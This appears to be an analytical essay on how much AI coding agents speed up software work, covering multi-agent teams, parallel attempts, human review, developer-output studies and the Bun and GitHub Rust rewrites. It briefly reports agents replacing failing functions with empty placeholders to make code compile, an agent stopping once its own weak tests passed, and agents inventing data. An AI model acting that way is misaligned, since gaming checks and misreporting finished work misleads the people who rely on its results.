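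Splitting the work helped more on some very long jobs. When Lyu and colleagues had agents work for hours on a program for viewing differences between files, the team using GPT-5.6 Sol scored clearly higher than the single agent at equal cost, in less than half the time. The single agent had written all 7,728 lines in one file, while the team had divided its code into 22 files. But on a compiler, the team scored lower than the single agent.

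Teams also become harder to coordinate as they grow. In *CooperBench* (2026), two agents that each added a feature to the same program succeeded less often than one agent that added both. On one set of tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. At 30%, a team needs an average of 3.3 attempts to succeed if failures are independent, which would cancel most of the saving from even a perfect four-way split.

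*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models as main agents and found that running more subagents at once does not reliably save more time. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. The models were weakest at combining the subagents' results, a step that is usually on the critical path.

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, varied the number of agents from 1 to 32 on web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, which they treat as the most efficient size. But total tokens rose as the team grew, so eight agents still used more tokens than one. Token counts alone also don't show whether the team of eight finished sooner.

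### The running example with several attempts at once

Repeated attempts need no splitting and no coordination. If each attempt succeeds with probability q and failures are independent, the chance that at least one of m attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − q)^m

In the running example with a check only at the end, q is 0.7. Three parallel attempts all fail with probability 0.3³, or 2.7%, so at least one succeeds 97.3% of the time. If the agents start another round whenever all three fail, the average time is 860 ÷ 0.973 = 884 seconds.

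| Attempts at once | At least one succeeds | Average time | Speedup | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 1,229 s | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 91% | 945 s | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 97.3% | 884 s | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 99.8% | 862 s | 4.2 | 5.0 |

A round of three uses three times the compute of a single attempt, and on average a little over twice what the agent would use by retrying one attempt at a time. Nearly all the benefit comes from the first two extra copies. More copies can't bring the time below 860 seconds, because every attempt still has to go through all 40 steps. (If some attempts happen to run faster than others, taking the first one that passes could save a little more.)

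These savings depend on having a test that can tell a good result from a bad one. Without a test, a majority vote among the copies can settle a short answer, but it usually can't choose a program, because two correct programs are rarely identical. An agent's own tests may also be too weak. Lyu and colleagues read 17 runs in which a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent built a difficult program, and in every run the agent stopped right after one of its own checks passed. In one of the tasks, which was to build a database tool, the agent's tests had never connected to a database.

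Suppose that a quarter of the failed results in the running example pass the test anyway. Then 70% of attempts are good and pass, and 7.5% are bad and pass, so about 10% of the accepted results are wrong (7.5 ÷ 77.5). Extra attempts make it more likely that at least one passes, but they don't change the share of passing results that are wrong.

Correlated failures, like those METR found with GPT-5, reduce the gain further. As a milder, invented case, suppose the agent always succeeds on 55% of tasks like the one in the example, never succeeds on 15%, and succeeds half the time on the other 30%. A single attempt still succeeds 70% of the time, but at least one of three attempts succeeds on 0.55 + 0.30 × (1 − 0.5³) = 81% of tasks, instead of the 97.3% expected if failures were independent.

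The next table assumes that the test is reliable and that the programmer takes over if all three attempts fail.

| How failures are related | At least one of three succeeds | Average time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 97.3% | 957 s | 3.8 |
| Partly repeated, as above | 81% | 1,535 s | 2.3 |
| Always repeated | 70% | 1,940 s | 1.9 |

If failures always repeat, the two extra copies triple the compute and save no time. In the middle case, even unlimited copies would fail on 15% of tasks, and the average time could not fall below 860 + 0.15 × 3,600 = 1,400 seconds, which limits the speedup to 2.6. Copies of a different model might do better if they fail on different tasks.

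## Adding human review and checking the estimate against timed work

In the running example, the job ends as soon as the tests pass. At most software companies, a person must then review and approve the new code before it becomes part of the product. People also spend time describing the task at the start, and sometimes in the middle, when the agent needs permission to run a command. Even an agent with no serial bottleneck of its own would have to wait for people to complete these steps.

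Suppose that describing the task takes D seconds, the finished result waits Q seconds until a reviewer is free, and the review takes R seconds. Then:

total time = D + agent's time + Q + R

A faster model shortens only the agent's time. Agents in Zhu and colleagues' logs spent 92.3% of session time waiting for their users, but that figure includes the users' breaks, so it is little help in estimating the other terms.

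### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can comment on before someone merges it. The company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use.

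It reached the target in the tenth month. The average developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Because more developers were also active, the total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer's load therefore doubled, and the company changed how it reviewed:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
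|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

Thorough human review did not get faster. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of pull requests with written human comments took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company kept up by sending fewer changes through thorough human review.

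The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, nor did the share of follow-up bug fixes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain.

The main comparison takes the change in each developer's output after they started using AI and subtracts the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. The preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The rest of the doubling happened across all developers at once in early 2026, so this comparison can't show whether AI caused it.

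The same design can't show how much review limited output either, because automated review also reached everyone at about the same time, leaving no comparison group. He and colleagues used a weaker method for review, comparing AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month and adjusting for size. The AI-written ones took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, which suggests that the extra time went into understanding the code rather than fixing it. But developers may give AI the more complex changes, and He and colleagues describe this result as a correlation.

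The doubling also complicates the idea that review is a bottleneck. Review limits speed only while a company requires it, and this company required it less and less.

Other evidence suggests the pressure on reviewers is common. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured review in the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappeared when the paper weighted the figures by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it. The review rate fell below 30% for what the paper calls fleet operators,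 presumably people who run many agents at once. The same group's rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before they had such agents.

Reviewers also turn work down. Microsoft counted 878 pull requests from its coding agent in one large project over ten months. The team merged 535 of them, or 61%, and someone had to spend at least a little time on most of the unmerged ones.

### Much more code and slightly more releases

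Users don't benefit from a merged change until the company ships it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work of more than 100,000 developers through to release, when a project publishes a numbered version. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

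| Measure of output | With AI tools, as a multiple of output without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each stage combines what the previous stage produced with human effort. For a single stage, with X for the incoming code and H for human effort, the general form is:

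output = (a × X^ρ + (1 − a) × H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The weight a is the importance of the code, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how well more of one input makes up for a lack of the other. The estimated σ is 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. Suppose the two inputs have equal weight and both start at 1. Doubling the code then raises output to 1.21, and unlimited code raises it to only 1.26.

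Amdahl's law is the same formula with an elasticity of 0.5. With equal weights it allows a speedup of up to 2, so the developers' data imply a tighter limit than Amdahl's law does. One likely reason is that the slow part of a job is fixed under the law, but a large increase in new code gives reviewers more to read.

Review can't explain the whole pattern, though. The steepest drop, from 17.3 times the lines to 2.8 times the commits, comes before anyone else has to approve the code. AI tools may write longer code for the same change, or developers may throw much of it away. Review takes place during the later drop, from 2.5 times the pull requests to 1.3 times the releases, but so do testing the whole product and deciding whether it is worth publishing. Counting the output of each stage can't separate these causes.

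The study is stronger on whether the tools raised output at all. Before the developers adopted the tools, their activity did not trend differently from that of their matches. Demirer and colleagues also ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI as a check. Their data leave out most software that companies write for their own use.

They also found that more new apps have appeared on four app marketplaces since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the three months after launch has not grown. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them.

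### The final tally for the running example

If the hypothetical agent checks its work only at the end and starts over after each failure, it needs 1,229 seconds on average to add the feature. If a programmer then reviews the result for 10 minutes, the total rises to 1,829 seconds, and the speedup over the hour a programmer would take falls from 2.9 to 2.0.

Many companies also review code written by people. If the programmer's work needs 10 minutes of review too, it takes 4,200 seconds in total, and the speedup is 2.3.

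| Case | Agent's total | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 1,229 s | 2.9 |
| Review of the agent's work | 1,829 s | 2.0 |
| Review of both | 1,829 s | 2.3 |
| Review of the agent's work, 750 tokens a second | 1,295 s | 2.8 |
| Review of the agent's work, infinitely fast model and no overhead | 1,114 s | 3.2 |

Generating 750 tokens a second instead of 50 raises the speedup from 2.0 to 2.8. Without the human review, the same change would raise it from 2.9 to 5.2.

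Review also lowers the highest possible speedup from 10 to 3.8. Even an agent that thought instantly and never made a mistake would need 960 seconds, with 360 for tests and builds and 600 for review.

The review has a purpose, because tests miss some errors. As before, suppose that 70% of attempts are good and that a quarter of the bad ones pass the tests anyway. Then 77.5% of attempts reach the reviewer. If the reviewer catches every remaining error and sends the agent back to the start, the average time is:

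(860 + 0.775 × 600) ÷ 0.7 = 1,893 seconds

The speedup falls only from 2.0 to 1.9, and the programmer spends 11 minutes on review instead of 10. Adding 3 minutes to describe the feature to the agent would similarly reduce the speedup from 2.0 to 1.8.

Waiting for a reviewer matters far more. If the agent's code waits two hours for a review, the agent's total is 9,029 seconds, two and a half times as long as the programmer needs without review. If the programmer's code also waits two hours for a review, the programmer's total is 11,400 seconds, and the agent's speedup is 1.3. A manager who wants features sooner would then do better to shorten the review queue than to buy a faster model.

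The programmer's own time falls sixfold, from 60 minutes to 10, but the feature is ready only twice as soon. Someone who did nothing but review could approve six features an hour if enough agents were running. A faster model wouldn't raise that number, but clearer code or a better summary of the change might.

### Timing agents and people on the same tasks

The closest real comparisons for a speedup of 2 are experiments that time people with and without AI, because the times include writing prompts and checking results. In their review of earlier work, He and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which developers finished isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster. If "faster" means they needed that much less time, the speedups were between 1.3 and 2.3. In another trial, in early 2025, AI slowed down experienced developers working on open-source programs by 19%. All these experiments used older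 tools than the agent in the example, and the developers worked alongside the AI instead of handing it the whole task.

Comparisons of agents working alone give more extreme results in both directions. The agents in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* were much cheaper than people and perhaps 8.5 times as fast, but did worse work. If they took 11.7% of the human time, a share q of their results was usable, and a person had to redo the rest, then:

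speedup = 1 ÷ (0.117 + 1 − q)

The last column of the table adds human review of every result. Each review takes a tenth of the time a person would need to do the task.

| Usable results | Speedup without checking | Speedup with checking |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.5 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| 70% | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.4 |

A tenth may be too little when an agent has invented data, since the reviewer has to trace each figure back to its source. The low cost of an attempt doesn't help much, because the person who checks and repairs the work costs far more than the agent.

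The agents wrote programs for nearly everything, even for design work that people do by eye with a mouse. That probably helps explain their speed, since a short program can change a thousand spreadsheet cells at once. It may also explain some of the poor quality, if the agents never looked properly at what they had made.

Agents are much slower when they operate a computer through its screen. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) studied this with OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop programs. According to the summary in *cua-speedrun* (2026), the agents took longer than people. Most of the delay came from running the model to plan the next action, reflect on the last one and judge the outcome. Even the best of 16 agents took significantly more steps than the human reference solutions.

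For example, suppose a person takes 20 seconds to fill in four fields of a form and press a button, while an agent looks at the screen and runs the model for 10 seconds before each of the five actions. The agent would take 50 seconds. *OSWorld-Human* proposes grouping actions that need only one look at the screen. All five actions could then follow a single run of the model, and the agent would finish in little more than 10 seconds. Grouping fails if the form changes halfway, such as when choosing a country brings up new fields.

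The step counts compare the agents with an unusually demanding human baseline. The reference solutions are the best routes the researchers could work out and cross-check, whereas an ordinary office worker might open the wrong menu first.

The result is also from 2025. *cua-speedrun*, a benchmark of how fast such agents work, notes that several developers have since reported above-human scores for their models on a later version of OSWorld, and *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) uses longer tasks. An agent that scores above the human level completes more of the tasks but could still take longer on each one. But with models that write several hundred tokens a second, the 10 seconds per action in the example could fall to one or two, and the agent would be faster than the person even without grouping.

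### Two large programs translated into Rust

Two projects from 2026 appear to show much larger gains. Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript code. Its developers had written it in Zig, which leaves much of the memory management to the programmer, and mistakes there had caused many of Bun's crashes. In May, Bun's creator, Sumner, had a version of Claude Fable 5 that was not yet public translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, whose compiler rejects many such mistakes. According to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), the translation took 11 days and about $165,000 worth of tokens. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025.

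The work went like this:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig code in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide.
2. Copies of Claude translated 1,448 files. For each file, one copy wrote the Rust code, two others looked for mistakes in it, and another applied the corrections.
3. The compiler produced a list of about 16,000 errors, which 64 copies divided among themselves.
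4. The copies repaired whatever still failed until every test passed on all six platforms that Bun supports.

Few jobs suit agents as well as this one. The old program was a complete description of what the new one had to do, so nobody had to write a specification or decide what users wanted. The work divided naturally by file. Most importantly, Bun already had tests with more than a million individual checks, and because they were written in a third language, they worked just as well on the Rust version.

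Even so, writing the code took less time than making it work. The agents committed nearly 800,000 lines on the first day of translation, but none of it worked yet. They spent most of the remaining time getting it to compile and pass the tests. At one point, agents told to make the code compile replaced the faulty functions with empty placeholders, and Sumner had to change the instructions. The finished version introduced 19 known bugs, all of which the team has since fixed.

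Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. A year is 33 times as long as 11 days, but the comparison used so far counts only people's working hours. A working year has about 1,900 hours, and the agents could use all 264 hours of the 11 days, so the speedup is about 7. If the guess of a year is off by up to a factor of two in either direction, the speedup is between 3.6 and 14.

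The comparison is also between up to 64 agents and three people. Sixty-four copies running for 264 hours make about 16,900 hours of agent time, three times the 5,700 hours that the three engineers would have worked. By this count, each copy was slower than an engineer, and the project was fast because so many copies worked at once. The copies wrote 690 million tokens, an average of about 11 tokens a second each, so they must have spent much of the time reading, waiting for tools or idle. Sumner reports that a single slow search could freeze the machine's disk for minutes.

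Sumner merged the new code 11 days after the work started, and the team then put it through 11 rounds of automated security review. Claude Code began using the Rust version on 17 June, about six weeks after the work started. Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of Rust files inside the Claude Code program.

GitHub's project was larger and slower. The company translated the software that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript into more than 800,000 lines of Rust. This took about 14.5 weeks and $120,000 in tokens, according to *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026). Stephen Toub led the project, and colleagues reviewed the code and built the parts that connect it to other programs, although GitHub advertised it as the work of one engineer and a team of agents.

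InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the team worked in stages, with automated tests, human review and 128 pull requests, while continuing to release new versions. Sumner had rejected that approach for Bun because it would have needed a lot of temporary code. Working in stages may be one reason GitHub took nine times as long, but the two programs differ in too many ways to be sure.

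*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports Toub's estimate that the work would once have taken a whole team a year or two. That implies a calendar-time speedup of 3.6 to 7.2 times, or less if the agents worked through the night.

Both baselines are weak because nobody timed a team doing either translation, and the estimates come from the people who ran the AI projects, at companies that sell coding agents. A better baseline may never exist, because few companies would have paid people to do the work. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes a rewrite of this size as unaffordable before agents. Sumner wrote that the realistic alternative was to keep fixing bugs one at a time.

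The saving in human time is larger and easier to believe. If Sumner worked full-time, 11 days of one person's work replaced roughly 700 working days for the three engineers, more than a sixtyfold saving. Even if the engineers could have done it in half the time, the saving would be about thirtyfold.

That saving depended on people not reading every line. Jovanović points out that no human read all 800,000 lines at GitHub. Sumner read a lot of the new Bun code beside the old, but relied mainly on the tests and on the copies of Claude that looked for mistakes. The translation added about a million lines. At ten tokens a line and the human reading speed of 7 to 11 tokens a second used earlier, one person would need 250 to 400 hours, or six to ten working weeks, to read them all once. Had that been required, it would have been the longest stage of the project.
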